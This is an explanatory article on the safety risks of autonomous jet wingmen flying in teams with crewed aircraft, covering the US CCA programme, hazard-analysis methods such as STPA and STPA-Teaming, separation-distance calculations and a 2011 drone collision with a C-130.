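# Safety risks of autonomous aircraft that fly in teams with crewed aircraft

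## Crewed and autonomous aircraft flying as a team

In manned-unmanned teaming, crewed and uncrewed vehicles carry out a mission together, with the crew directing or cooperating with the uncrewed ones. In the air, the crewed lead is the aircraft with people aboard that directs the team, and an uncrewed wingman is an autonomous aircraft that flies with it and carries out its instructions. Air forces want such teams mostly because they want more aircraft. *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development* (Seck, 2026) puts the cost of the American wingman at roughly a third of a traditional fighter's, so an air force can buy more of them. It can also send them ahead with sensors and missiles, and lose one without losing a pilot.

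Helicopter crews have flown in teams with drones for about a decade. The US Army's AH-64E Apache, a two-seat attack helicopter, can receive live video from an MQ-1C Gray Eagle, a propeller-driven surveillance drone. The crew can point the drone's camera or change its course while the helicopter stays hidden behind a ridge. A NATO standard, STANAG 4586, sorts these arrangements into five levels. At level 1 the crew receives the drone's data indirectly, and at level 2 directly from the drone. Level 3 adds control of the sensors, level 4 control of the flight path, and level 5 launch and recovery. The scale doesn't cover how much the drone does on its own, which matters much more when the drone is a jet.

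The US Air Force calls its jet programme Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). The first two designs are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, prototypes whose production versions are the FQ-42 and FQ-44. CCAs fly at jet speed and can carry air-to-air missiles. A CCA may have to work near a fighter that is turning hard, whereas a Gray Eagle can circle thousands of feet above its helicopter. A pilot flying the fighter cannot also steer a CCA by hand in those conditions, so software has to do most of the CCA's flying.

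### Remote control, automatic flight, mission autonomy and learned controllers

News reports call nearly any aircraft without a cockpit "autonomous". The term covers four kinds of control, which fail in different ways.

| Kind of control | What people decide | What the software does | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Every turn, climb and change of power, over a radio link | Little beyond keeping the aircraft stable | The link drops or lags, or the operator misreads the picture |
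| Automatic flight | The route, in advance | Moves the controls to follow it | It follows a wrong number, or a plan that no longer fits |
| Mission autonomy | The task and its limits | Chooses manoeuvres and tactics | It flies a manoeuvre well that nobody nearby expected |
| Learned controller | The training scenarios and the scoring | Whatever the training produced | It behaves oddly in situations unlike its training |

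A learned controller can do the job of an autopilot or of mission autonomy. Its behaviour comes from training, usually of a neural network, rather than from rules that engineers wrote, so nobody can read through the rules to find out what it will do in a case that the training left out. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how Centaur, software from the German company Helsing, took full control of a Saab Gripen E fighter and flew air combat against a second, piloted Gripen, while a person aboard the first aircraft supervised. Centaur uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a score, and Helsing says it can gain decades of virtual combat experience in 24 hours. That figure doesn't show how many of the simulated fights had a friendly aircraft close by.

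Automatic flight is much older and engineers understand it far better, but errors in it still cause crashes. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash of a YFQ-42A that April to an autopilot miscalculation.

Sources use different labels for the autonomy of these aircraft. Wood and colleagues use "full mission autonomy" for a system that takes a broad goal and works out its own plan, and they include wingmen such as Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat. The US Air Force calls its own wingmen "semi-autonomous". In both accounts, a pilot assigns the task and software works out the flying, but the Air Force reserves the decision to fire for a person. Specifying which decisions the software makes, and who can overrule it, is more informative than either label.

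In the CCA programme, mission autonomy and flight control are separate products. The flight control software keeps the aircraft stable and belongs to the airframe. The mission autonomy software sits above it, and the U.S. Air Force buys it from a pool of six companies as "software sold separately", according to its June 2026 announcement, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. A common government-owned architecture lets one company's software run on another company's aircraft. Collins Aerospace's software flew the YFQ-42A in February 2026 (General Atomics, *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight*, 2026), and a YFQ-44A used two vendors' software in a single flight the same month (Anduril, *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software*, 2026).

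Engineers can change the tactics software without altering the flight controls or their built-in limits, which helps safety. But after an update, a pilot who has learned how a wingman behaves may find that the same aircraft turns differently.

### One mission, from take-off to landing

The mission below combines separate tests and stated plans. Judging by comments from Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett of the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how to use CCAs, nobody had flown the whole sequence live with them by September 2026. *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) quotes him as expecting the first "end-to-end chain" demonstration in December.

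Suppose one fighter and two CCAs are to patrol a block of airspace. Planners load the route, boundaries and fallback instructions into the CCAs, and maintainers fuel and arm them. An operator on the ground commands them at this stage. That operator need not be a specialist. Front-line airmen, rather than engineers or test pilots, controlled every YFQ-44A sortie during an exercise at Edwards Air Force Base in California, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*.

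The operator orders the take-off, and the aircraft performs it automatically. The YFQ-44A flew semi-autonomously even on its first flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril’s CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously*. The crewed fighter may take off from a different base, since the Air Force does not want to limit CCAs to the runways that crewed aircraft use. During the transit, the CCAs follow their planned route while the ground operator monitors them and air traffic controllers keep other traffic away.

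Each CCA then joins the fighter by flying to an assigned position relative to it, no closer than the separation minimum, the smallest distance the rules allow between two aircraft. The ground operator hands command to the fighter's pilot, who gives orders over a data link. In the first such test for the CCA effort, in October 2025, the pilot of an F-22 fighter used a tablet to give orders, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025).

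The pilot of the crewed aircraft gives the autonomous aircraft broad orders rather than setting details such as bank angles. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) reports that an F-22 pilot ordered an MQ-20, an older General Atomics jet that stands in for a CCA, to perform tactical manoeuvres, adjust waypoints, fly a combat air patrol and carry out simulated engagements. Mission autonomy turns an order such as "patrol here" into headings, speeds and turns, and flight control software turns those into movements of the control surfaces. An unexpected turn could therefore come from the order, the way the mission autonomy carried it out, or the flight controls, and all three look the same from the cockpit.

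If a target appears, a person decides whether to release a weapon, and the aircraft can then run the firing sequence within limits set by the pilot, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. Afterwards, the pilot hands the CCAs back to the ground operator, and the aircraft fly home and land automatically. Ground crews approach once the engines have stopped and the weapons are safe. If the data link fails at any point, nobody is commanding the aircraft, and it follows the instructions planners loaded before take-off.

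### Who is in danger

The crew of the lead aircraft fly closest to the autonomous wingmen, so most of the hazards reach them first. A wingman can hit them, make them break away so sharply that they lose control or hit something else, or distract them when they need to focus on their own aircraft. If it carries missiles, it can also fire on them by mistake. The other fighters, the tankers, the crewed chase planes that accompany test flights, and airliners near the transit route are also at risk. Ground crews work next to jet intakes and live weapons, around an aircraft with no pilot to make eye contact with. People on the ground beneath the aircraft are also at risk, and they have not agreed to it.

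Removing the pilot from a wingman aircraft protects only that pilot. The aircraft has the same mass, speed and fuel, so a crash is as dangerous as before for everyone else. Crashes may also become more likely. A human wingman looks out of the window, notices that the lead aircraft has turned early, and can try to steer a failing jet away from houses before ejecting. Software and sensors have to take over each of these tasks, and designers can easily overlook tasks that were never written down as part of the pilot's job.

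The risk to the lead aircraft's crew also depends on the number of wingmen. An air force might replace one human wingman with four uncrewed ones that are individually just as safe. If each has a probability *p* of colliding with the lead on a given flight, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one hits the lead is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴, which is nearly 4*p* when *p* is small. Each uncrewed wingman would therefore have to be about four times as safe as the human to keep the risk to the lead's crew the same. The team also contains ten pairs of aircraft that could collide, instead of one. Six of those pairs have nobody aboard, but falling wreckage could still endanger people on the ground.

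Wingmen that run the same software will not fail fully independently. Shared faults bring the chance of any collision somewhat below 4*p*, but they make a failure more dangerous when it happens, because a pilot can avoid one errant aircraft more easily than four.

For now, distance from the flights protects most people on the ground. The Air Force fired a missile from a YFQ-44A over a remote part of the Mojave Desert, and the US Federal Aviation Administration restricts where and when uncrewed aircraft, including military ones, may fly. This protection weakens as the aircraft start to fly more widely.

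### How far teaming has come by December 2026

Reports often fail to distinguish a CCA that flies near a crewed aircraft from one that the crewed aircraft's pilot directs. Flying a CCA beside a fighter shows that it can hold its position and that the two can share airspace, but a ground operator may be commanding it the whole time, and a photograph of the formation doesn't show who is in command. When the fighter's pilot directs the CCA, the flight also tests the data link, the cockpit display, and whether the mission autonomy does what the pilot meant.

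Crewed fighters first directed stand-in drones rather than the actual CCAs. After the F-22 tests with the MQ-20, an F-35 controlled the same type of drone over a satellite link in May 2026, as Seck reports. The CCAs themselves began by flying near crewed aircraft. In September, *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026) reported those flights and described a "true" teaming demonstration as something Anduril was still working toward. A week later, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) reported much the same about the other design, which had flown with an F-35A and an F-15E. A crewed fighter first directed a CCA in early October, when an F-22 pilot took control of a YFQ-44A, according to *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026).

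The next advance was formation flight between uncrewed wingmen. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reported in November that Hivemind, mission autonomy software from the company Shield AI, had flown several CCAs in formation. The CCAs also carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. Comoglio (2026), in *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*, gives the date as 26 October, citing Shield AI. A formation of uncrewed aircraft is a sensible place to find mistakes, since a collision within it kills no aircrew. But it is weaker evidence about flying with people, because software can share its next turn with other software before making it, and a human lead under attack often will not.

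Singsit (2026) reports in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* that a YFQ-42A had also launched its first missile from an internal bay by the start of December. By then, both designs were on their way to Exercise Emerald Flag, part of a series focused on networks and command links that the Air Force's 96th Test Wing has led in Florida since 2020. Trevithick and Altman report that flight trackers showed two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flying from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada to Tyndall in Florida, roughly 1,785 miles away. The aircraft cannot refuel in the air. The Air Force would have needed special clearances for the trip, and Trevithick and Altman are certain that crewed chase planes went along.

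Emerald Flag is the CCAs' first large exercise, and the first in which they join crewed fighters of two generations in one offensive operation. Bartlett expected the CCAs to play a small part. He hoped the exercise would build trust in the aircraft as much as answer technical questions, such as whether the button a pilot pushes to say "target" works properly. That trust could be misplaced, since pilots can come to trust a wingman only because it has not failed yet.

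The Air Force ordered both designs into production in June 2026, before a pilot in a crewed aircraft had directed either one. It plans to have more than 150 combat-capable CCAs by the end of the decade and eventually about 1,000; Trevithick and Altman give an intermediate goal of at least 500 by 2032. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who runs the purchase, has argued that an "85% solution" in service today is better than a perfect one that never arrives. That argument is fair for range or radar performance, but weak if the missing 15% includes the ability to keep clear of the crewed lead aircraft.

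### Programmes in other countries

Australia has publicly shown the most progress. Boeing developed the MQ-28 Ghost Bat there for the Royal Australian Air Force, and in the summer of 2026 the aircraft took part in Valiant Shield, a large exercise in the Pacific, months before the American CCAs joined a large exercise of their own. *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield* (D'Urso, 2026) describes photographs of the MQ-28 in flight with a US F-15EX fighter. The photographs establish only that the two aircraft flew near each other.

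Turkey's Baykar is developing the Kizilelma, a jet that Wood and colleagues class with the MQ-28 as a future subordinate to human pilots. In Europe, Helsing has focused on software with its Gripen flights. According to Army Recognition's *US Air Force conducts first flight of YFQ-42A fighter drone*, General Atomics plans a version of the YFQ-42A for European customers with its German affiliate. The article also lists programmes in Japan, India and the United Kingdom.

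China displayed four new uncrewed jet designs at its September 2025 victory parade in Beijing. It has also built a two-seat version of its J-20 stealth fighter, and analysts expect the second crew member to direct drones while the pilot flies. This would reduce the pilot's workload, but it would also put a second person at risk if a drone flying with the fighter made a mistake. It is not publicly known how much the Chinese drones can do without human direction.

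## Finding the hazards before the first joint flight

Safety engineers begin by listing the ways a team of aircraft could come to harm. The oldest methods base that list on component failures. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers take each component in turn, list the ways it can fail, and trace the effects through the rest of the aircraft. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident, such as a collision, and work back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. If a collision requires two failures, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per flight, the calculated chance of a collision is 1 in a million per flight, provided that the failures are independent.

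These methods suit pumps and wiring, but they are harder to apply to software, which doesn't wear out. Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that software contributes to accidents mostly by doing exactly what its developers intended, when those developers made a wrong assumption about the system or overlooked a situation. People who supervise automation also make mistakes that no failure rate captures, because they lose track of what it is doing.

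Thomas (2020), in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, uses the example of a Learjet 60 crash that killed four people in South Carolina in September 2008. Tyres burst during the take-off run, and the pilots tried to stop. Debris damaged the sensors that detect whether the aircraft is on the ground, so the control system, working as designed, treated it as airborne and stowed the thrust reversers. The engines then pushed the aircraft forward while the pilots were commanding reverse thrust.

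An accident can also happen without any failure. In *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, Bowers and Thomas (2024) describe a case based on the X-47B, a US Navy test drone that could land itself on a carrier. The drone comes in to land with little fuel. Its software abandons a landing if the crosswind is too strong, and it estimates the crosswind from how far the aircraft slips sideways at altitude. The wind is strong at altitude but mild at the landing site, so the software abandons a landing that would have been safe. The remote operator has heard that the wind on the ground is fine and gets no crosswind figure from the drone. The operator therefore expects it to land, and requests another landing instead of sending the command that would force one. The software abandons that landing too, with less fuel left. Every sensor has read correctly and every rule has worked, so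 an analysis based on failure rates would miss this hazard.

Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, whether a person or a program, has a model of the thing it controls, gives commands based on that model, and updates the model from feedback. Accidents happen when these control loops fail to keep the system within safe limits, for example because a part breaks or a controller's model is out of date.

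Robertson (2019) used the method to analyze autonomous wingmen in *Systems theoretic process analysis Applied to manned-unmanned teaming*, an MIT master's thesis. Robertson criticized earlier safety studies of autonomous aircraft for calculating how likely a component was to fail, which is a different task from preventing a hazard. The thesis follows a team through eight phases of a mission, with surveillance and air combat as the two cases, and traces each requirement to the hazard it addresses and the loss that hazard could cause. It also covers security, since an enemy who reads the team's communications can ruin a mission without physically attacking an aircraft.

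### Have Leash, step by step

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) builds on Robertson's work. It analyses Have Leash, a hypothetical flight test from the US Air Force Research Laboratory in which a neural network flies a wingman into formation with a crewed lead. An independent safety filter alters any command that would bring the wingman too close to the lead or take it out of the test range. The wingman stands in for an uncrewed aircraft but carries a safety pilot and a test engineer. It is either the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, or a Learjet. Only two aircraft fly, in daylight and clear weather, and the lead follows a pre-planned manoeuvre. These conditions remove much of what makes teaming difficult in combat, but they make the problem small enough to analyse signal by signal.

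Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent. Have Leash lists five: death or injury, damage to property on the ground, damage to or destruction of an aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and failure to achieve the mission's goals. Mission failure is a safety concern because a failed test means another flight, which puts people at risk again.

The second step is to list the hazards, the states of the system that can lead to those losses.

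| Hazard in Have Leash | Losses it can lead to |
|---|---|
| An aircraft breaks the separation minimum from another aircraft or terrain | Injury, ground damage, aircraft damage |
| An aircraft loses control | Injury, ground damage, aircraft damage |
| An aircraft leaves its allowed airspace | Injury, ground damage, aircraft damage, prohibited airspace |
| An aircraft manoeuvres too hard for its pilot or structure | Injury, ground damage, aircraft damage |
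| An aircraft loses its test data before anyone can copy it | Mission failure |
| An aircraft doesn't carry out the planned operations | Mission failure |

The hazard of manoeuvring too hard was identified in earlier work on automatic ground collision avoidance, where designers had to ensure that the rescue manoeuvre didn't injure the pilot. The opposite of each hazard becomes a design constraint, such as that the aircraft shall keep its separation or shall stay in control.

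Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. In Have Leash, the ground station is at the top, the lead below it and the wingman at the bottom, with other aircraft to the side. Inside the wingman, the network sends its command to the safety filter, which passes it or a corrected version to a selector. The selector also receives the safety pilot's commands. A separate monitor switches the selector to the pilot if the aircraft exceeds limits such as those on speed and load, or if the pilot asks for control. The airframe reports its state to all of them.

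Hobbs and colleagues found gaps in their own design this way. It needed six more signals, including one to show the pilot the network's status and another to show whose commands the selector was passing on. They also noticed that crews would have to change the boundaries of the test area in flight, so somebody had to check that the aircraft still had room to turn away from a new boundary before the safety filter received it.

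The diagram also shows how a test differs from operations. Hobbs and colleagues placed the lead above the wingman because the lead would command the wingman in operations. But in the test, the lead may not be able to see the wingman, and the wingman's safety pilot has the final say on safety. Engineers reusing the analysis for a wingman with nobody aboard would have to redraw that part of the diagram and analyze it again.

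The fourth step is to check every command for four ways it could be unsafe: the controller gives it when it shouldn't, doesn't give it when it should, gives it too early or too late, or holds it for too long or too short a time. Each unsafe command is defined together with its context, such as a left turn when the lead aircraft is 200 feet to the left. In Have Leash, the safety filter's correction can arrive late because its calculation overran its time slot. A safety pilot who doesn't know the limits well can take over too early, which spoils the test but doesn't hurt anyone.

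The analysts then look for causal scenarios, the reasons an unsafe command might occur. Hobbs and colleagues had already collected 14 common scenarios, partly from interviews, and two of them apply only to flying with other aircraft.

In one hazard, the wingman manoeuvres in a way the lead doesn't expect. This can break the separation minimum, take an aircraft out of its airspace or cause a violent manoeuvre. In the other, the wingman limits where the lead can fly. If the lead needs to turn right and the wingman is there, the lead's pilot can wait, climb or turn the wrong way. Hobbs and colleagues add loss of control and an abandoned plan to the possible results. The safety filter may not help, because its collision rule is a minimum distance between the two aircraft, and a wingman can keep that distance for the whole flight and still be in the lead's way.

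Hobbs and colleagues wrote softer rules, closer to formation etiquette. Within 500 feet of the lead, the wingman should keep its nose at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail and fly no higher than the lead. Between 100 and 300 feet, it should close at less than 10 feet per second, and it should avoid lingering in the lead's jet wash. The network loses points in training for breaking these rules. In flight, the filter does not enforce them, and the safety pilot decides whether to step in.

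### One bad position report

The lead regularly sends the wingman a report of its position, speed and attitude. One unsafe control action on the list is sending an inaccurate report, perhaps because of a faulty sensor or corrupted data. Hobbs and colleagues write that the wingman could then come too close, join up in the wrong place, or fly through the jet wash and lose control. The last step turns scenarios like these into requirements.

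For example, suppose the wingman has orders to fly 500 feet from the lead, and the position report puts the lead 400 feet further away than it is. The network steers for a point 500 feet from the reported position but only 100 feet from the real aircraft. The safety filter uses the same report, so it also calculates a distance of 500 feet and does not change the command. A fault tree that treated the network and the filter as independent would multiply two small probabilities and underestimate the risk, because a single wrong report can make both fail.

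The main requirement that follows is a reasonableness check. The lead, the wingman or both must check whether the reported position is feasible. A wingman that receives an invalid report must say why it is invalid, notify whoever is in control, and follow a contingency plan. Related requirements fill in the details:

- The lead monitors its own sensors and marks a doubtful value as invalid before sending it.
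- All parts of a report come from the same instant, so that an old position never travels with a new velocity.
- Both aircraft keep their clocks synchronised, and the wingman tolerates small delays.

A jet at 400 knots covers nearly 340 feet in half a second. Software can project an old position forward, but it needs the clocks to calculate how old that position is.

The check catches sudden errors more easily than gradual ones. If the 400-foot error appears between two reports a tenth of a second apart, the lead seems to have moved at 4,000 feet per second, and even a crude check will reject that. If the error grows by 5 feet per second, it looks like a speed difference of about three knots and reaches 400 feet in 80 seconds without any single report looking wrong. Hobbs and colleagues also have a remedy for gradual errors, which is for the safety pilot to compare the instruments with the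 view outside. An uncrewed wingman would need another independent measurement of the lead's position.

The contingency plan needs the same scrutiny. Hobbs and colleagues suggest holding the current path, circling or returning to base, but the first is a poor choice for a wingman closing on the lead. They acknowledge that writing these plans will take substantial work and create further requirements, and they describe their tables as work in progress.

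### Hazards that need more than one controller

Standard STPA examines one controller's commands at a time, so it misses cases in which two commands are each safe alone but hazardous together. Larger teams have many more of these cases. In *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023) sorted 101 interactions from the aerospace literature by how the controllers work together, such as whether they share authority, hand it over, or join and leave the team in flight. Systems not yet fielded used more of these arrangements than systems in service. They note that their sample wasn't representative, but the finding fits the direction of the CCA programme, where a wingman passes from a ground operator to a pilot and back during one mission.

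Kopeikin (2024), in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, extended the method to deal with this. In STPA-Teaming, the analyst lists combinations of commands instead of single ones. If two controllers can each give or withhold two commands, there are 2⁴, or 16, combinations, and for each one the analyst asks in what situation it would be dangerous. A similar list covers the order in which commands start and stop. The procedure looks for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches of authority. On a patrol with one fighter and two CCAs, they might look like this:

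- In a gap, nobody gives a command that the situation needs. A stray aircraft crosses the patrol area. The fighter's pilot expects the ground operator to move the CCAs, the operator expects the pilot to do it, and the CCAs fly on.
- In an overlap, two controllers command the same aircraft. The pilot sends a CCA below the fighter, the ground operator tells it to climb, and it follows the later order up through the fighter's altitude.
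- A transfer can go wrong halfway. The operator hands over a CCA during a turn towards the fighter and stops watching it, before the pilot has started to.
- In a mismatch, one person is responsible for a result that another controls. The pilot has to keep the formation safely spaced, but only the ground operator can change the separation minimum loaded into the CCAs.

Nothing has broken in any of these, and each person has behaved sensibly given what they knew.

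Kopeikin tried STPA-Teaming on a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft that an earlier hazard analysis had already covered. The method is designed to trace unsafe combinations of commands back to how controllers share, pass on and coordinate control, and it found causes that the earlier analysis had missed. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because Kopeikin also invented the method and a second careful analysis of any system tends to find something new. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* (Bishop, 2024) has since applied the method to laser links between aircraft, so at least one other analyst can use it, though Bishop and Kopeikin had the same supervisor.

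Software that changes plans too quickly can also be a hazard. In an example that Kopeikin and colleagues take from related work, software proposes a plan for the fleet and the operator has to approve it. The software revises the plan so often that the operator never finishes reviewing it and eventually approves a version that no longer suits the mission. *STPA Hazard Analysis of Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerials Systems* (Johnson, 2021) applies standard STPA to one operator supervising several drones.

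A separate extension, STPA-Coordination, covers nine elements of working together, such as authority, communication and predictability. *A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach to Design Advanced Autonomy for Air Dominance* (Pennington, 2024) applied it to autonomous wingmen in air combat, identifying 290 loss scenarios and causal factors and deriving 83 design considerations from them. *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) presented the method in the journal *Safety Science*.

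The most recent application, *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026), used observations from a five-day Norwegian military course in which operators managed up to three drones. One operator assigned the tasks and another looked after the aircraft, and they swapped roles. Around the swaps, operators sometimes couldn't tell whether a message was an order or a suggestion from a colleague, and tasks started late. Alerts about new detections piled up until people missed some. The drones' fallback procedures for a lost link or a low battery worked reliably, but operators were still unsure which sensor a drone would favour or whether it would continue its task. The study covered only small drones in a training course and didn't test whether another method would have caught the same problems. Still, it shows that confusion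 over authority, which Kopeikin derived from theory, happens among trained operators with only three aircraft.

### Results on real aircraft

Have Leash was hypothetical, but the 40th Flight Test Squadron's project involved a real aircraft, the XQ-58A, a jet drone in the US military's largest size class. Bowers and Thomas's team ran STPA before learned controllers flew it in July 2023. They treated the controllers as a black box that could do anything at any time, and examined whether the safeguards around it would still work. The analysis took eleven days over three sessions, including some training.

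They found three weaknesses. The limiters capped each command but did not stop dangerous combinations of commands, or a series of commands that made the aircraft swing more and more widely. Testers could not easily change the speed and altitude at which the aircraft disabled the controller, so they could only test that safeguard by flying up to the real limits. The remote pilot also had no direct sign of what the controller was doing, and the display could show "autonomy mode" when the controller wasn't in control.

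The design was already fixed by then, so the team had to cover some of these problems with test procedures that Bowers and Thomas call heavy-handed. They recommend doing the analysis during design, which is possible because STPA can start from an early concept (Leveson, *STPA Handbook*, 2018). The Air Force has already ordered the CCAs into production, so hazards that emerge from joint flights will probably have to be handled with software changes and rules for pilots.

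The broadest comparison with older methods comes from civil aviation. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project in which experts from NASA, the UN's aviation agency and the American, European and Brazilian regulators learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already been through standard safety assessments. Until the experts had finished, the organisers did not tell them which problems had later appeared in service. The experts found real flaws that the standard assessments had missed.

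Withholding the answers makes this better evidence than most. The test is still favourable to STPA, since Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook and much of the rest of the report is the participants' opinion. Most of them believed, for example, that STPA would have caught the Boeing 737 MAX's automation problems more reliably than current practice, but those problems were already widely known by then.

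### Analysts, numbers and probabilities

The results depend heavily on who does the work. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, says analysts need about 40 hours of hands-on instruction. Even trained analysts have to decide what to include in the control structure, and the method has no step that reveals what they left out. Hobbs and colleagues included the status signals that go to the pilot but left the display out of their diagram to keep it simple. On the XQ-58A, one of the three weaknesses was in what a status label meant. To address the risk of omissions, Bowers and Thomas call for pilots, operators and system engineers to work together in person for at least five days. The regulators' project is somewhat reassuring, because its participants were new to the method and still found real flaws. They also thought the results were easier for pilots and test engineers to review than those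 of current methods, which gives other people a chance to notice what the analysts missed.

Team size is a harder problem. With two possible commands for each controller, a lead and one wingman have 16 combinations. Two wingmen bring the total to 64 and four bring it to 1,024, not counting timing or the ground operator. Hobbs and colleagues kept to a formation of two and left larger ones to future work. Kopeikin addresses the problem with an algorithm that works at a more abstract level and automates part of the listing, but somebody must still judge which combinations are dangerous and when. Harel (2026), in *STPD*, is less hopeful and sees a "fundamental limitation" in how STPA handles complex systems spread over many people and machines, though he is also proposing an extension of his own. Listing every combination is probably not feasible for a team whose membership changes in flight,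 and it may be wiser to restrict who can command what.

STPA also gives no probabilities. An analyst can use it to show that a drifting position report could cause a collision, but not to estimate whether that would happen once in a thousand flights or once in ten million. Leveson doesn't consider this a defect, because in her account risk depends on how well the controls enforce the safety constraints, and failure probabilities leave out most of what goes wrong. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021) makes the related point that hazards nobody can quantify are left out of the US military's risk matrix, a grid of likelihood and severity, until they cause an accident. The argument is strongest for learned controllers, which have no service history to estimate a failure rate from.

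Pennington's analysis alone produced 290 scenarios and causes, and a programme that can address only fifty of them needs a way to choose which. Hobbs and colleagues write that designers must decide how often the safety filter may miss a dangerous command and how often it may override a safe one. STPA can show that these two rates matter, but designers have to get the numbers from another source.

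## Setting the separation distance and the accident rate to be met

The first hazard on the Have Leash list is an aircraft breaking the separation minimum. Before anyone can design or test for that hazard, someone must decide how many feet the minimum is and how often a wingman may break it. The distance depends mostly on mechanics. The rate is harder to set because it depends on how much risk people will accept, and proving that a wingman meets it is harder still.

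### The room a closing wingman needs

Suppose a wingman is catching up with its lead and has to stop closing before the two touch. It may already be nearer than its instruments show. It goes on closing while the sensors, data link, software and control surfaces respond, and then it needs room to slow down. The distance it needs is

*d* = *e* + *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

where *e* is the combined error in the two aircraft's positions, *v* the closing speed, *t* the delay before the wingman starts to brake, and *a* the relative braking acceleration, which is how quickly the wingman can reduce the closing speed. The table uses 30 feet of position error throughout. A closing speed of 100 feet per second is about 59 knots, and 2 g is 64.4 feet per second squared.

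| Closing speed | Relative braking | Delay | Error + delay + braking | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ft/s | 2 g | 0.5 s | 30 + 50 + 78 | 158 ft |
| 100 ft/s | 2 g | 2 s | 30 + 200 + 78 | 308 ft |
| 100 ft/s | 1 g | 0.5 s | 30 + 50 + 155 | 235 ft |
| 100 ft/s | 1 g | 2 s | 30 + 200 + 155 | 385 ft |
| 10 ft/s | 2 g | 0.5 s | 30 + 5 + 1 | 36 ft |
| 10 ft/s | 2 g | 2 s | 30 + 20 + 1 | 51 ft |

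Half a second is a reasonable allowance for an automatic system to react, but a person who has to notice the problem first could easily need more than two seconds. At 100 feet per second, an extra second and a half of delay adds 150 feet, almost twice the whole braking distance at 2 g.

The braking figure depends on the lead as well as the wingman. If the wingman can pull away at 2 g but the lead turns towards it at 1 g, only 1 g of relative braking is left. If the lead turns at 2 g, there is no relative braking and no separation distance is enough. The lead's pre-planned manoeuvre in Have Leash limits how hard it turns towards the wingman. A fighter pilot under attack can't keep to a planned manoeuvre, so designers of an operational wingman would have to assume a much harder turn and increase the separation distance to allow for it.

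The formula also assumes that the closing speed stays constant during the delay, but a faulty controller might make the wingman accelerate. If the wingman accelerates towards the lead at 1 g for two seconds before it begins to brake, it covers another 64 feet and reaches a closing speed of 164 feet per second. It then needs about 504 feet instead of 308.

The 50-foot gap in the formation rules that Hobbs and colleagues wrote for Have Leash is much smaller than 158 feet. It is feasible because the same rules limit the final approach to 10 feet per second. At that speed, the formula gives 36 feet for an automatic response and 51 feet for a two-second one, so the 50-foot gap is comfortable for the first and one foot short for the second. The slow approach also leaves more time to respond, since crossing from 300 feet to 100 feet takes at least 20 seconds at 10 feet per second and only two seconds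 at 100 feet per second.

The limit also depends on which points the software measures between. An F-16's nose is about 25 feet ahead of the point given in its position report, according to Hobbs and colleagues. When two aircraft of that size touch nose to tail, their reported positions are about 50 feet apart. Engineers therefore have to add the aircraft's dimensions to the distances in the table before setting a limit in software that compares position reports.

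A fixed minimum distance is not enough, because a wingman can be outside it and already closing too fast to stop in time. A better requirement ties distance to closing speed and assigns each term to the engineers who control it. For the 158-foot case, the navigation engineers have to keep the combined error below 30 feet, the software and data-link engineers together have half a second for delays, and the flight control engineers have to deliver 2 g. If the data link needs two seconds, the programme can fix the link, slow the approach or fly 150 feet further apart.

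### A collision where separation depended on procedure

A separation distance only works if a person or system detects when aircraft are getting too close. *War zones*, a 2014 Washington Post investigation based on military accident records, describes a collision on 15 August 2011 near Forward Operating Base Sharana in eastern Afghanistan. An Army ground crew was flying an RQ-7B Shadow, a 375-pound surveillance drone, when it collided with an Air Force C-130 Hercules transport that was descending to land at the base. The two aircraft were a quarter of a mile above the ground. The Shadow hit the transport's left wing between two propellers, and fuel poured out. The C-130's crew shut down one engine and landed within two minutes, unhurt. About 50 seconds later, the drone's operator radioed the tower that he had lost track of his aircraft.

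A military spokesman called the damage light, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, but on the cockpit recording the pilot described a big hole in the aeroplane.

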